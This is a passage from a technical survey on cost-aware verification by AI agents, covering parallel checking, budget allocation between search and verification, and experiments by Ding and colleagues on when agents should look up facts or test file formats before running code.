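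Their system also reduces the delay from checking by letting later subtasks start while a verifier is still working. If the verifier changes the result substantially, the system discards the later work and repeats it. On coding tasks, this cut the average time to a fully verified result by 48.7%. In the model, running checks in parallel lowers the waiting part of the check cost, c, but adds the expected cost of discarded work. Parallel checking is suitable only for steps that the agent can undo.

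*Anytime Verified Agents* (Patel, 2026) compares the costs of policies at equal reliability. Its system uses estimates of uncertainty and the value of information to divide a budget between searching for solutions, sampling more answers and verifying them. On math, question-answering and coding tasks with GPT-5 and GPT-4o, the system cost less than always verifying, searching to a fixed depth or taking a majority vote. The value-of-information model predicts that moving effort to where it prevents the most loss saves money. But the system changes three kinds of effort at once, so the result doesn't show that selective verification alone would save money.

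### When the price of looking varies

A fixed policy can look good in a trial because it suits the penalty the researchers chose for checking. Ding and colleagues avoided this by varying the penalty. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B answered 1,000 questions about little-known facts and could look up information first. A right answer earned 1 point without a look-up and between 0.10 and 0.65 points after one, depending on the question.

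| Policy | Questions looked up | Right answers | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never look up | 0% | 22.6% | 0.226 |
| Always look up | 100% | 57.8% | 0.213 |
| Agent decides | 61.4% | 50.1% | 0.283 |
| Agent decides, given its probability of being right | 65.3% | 51.2% | 0.293 |

Looking up every time produced more than twice as high a share of right answers as never looking up, but it earned fewer points. Measuring only accuracy would have led to the opposite conclusion.

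The table lacks a policy that, like the all-or-none rule, considers how much a lookup reduces the reward for a right answer but treats all questions alike. The average accuracies imply that such a policy should look up information whenever a right answer would still earn more than 0.39 points, and that it would have earned about 0.26 on average. The agent that made its own decisions earned more, so it must have been able to distinguish, to some extent, the questions it could already answer. Giving it a probability added another 0.010, which is small enough to be chance with 1,000 questions.

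That probability came from the agent's stated confidence, which Ding and colleagues corrected using other questions whose answers they knew. The correction reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 62 percentage points to 3. The benefit was much clearer in the simpler game with boxes, where the researchers could supply the exact probabilities. The same model followed the best policy in 94% of games with the probabilities and in 23% without them.

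In their other experiment, which is closer to an agent's work, the agent had to write code to read a data file without knowing the file's format. It could test one feature of the format at a time, or run its code and see whether it worked. The file's name gave hints about the format, and the relative prices of tests and code runs varied. Always testing first and always running the code first each did well over only part of the price range, as the model predicts when the break-even point depends on the price.

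Training on the task at every penalty level did not teach the agent when to skip a test. Its rewards reflected the penalties for testing and running code, but after training it still always tested before running any code, even when the penalty for testing was relatively high, and earned an average of 0.259. A second agent had the same training but also received probabilities for each format, which a small model estimated from the file name. It sometimes ran the code first, did so less often as the penalty for running code rose, and earned 0.268.
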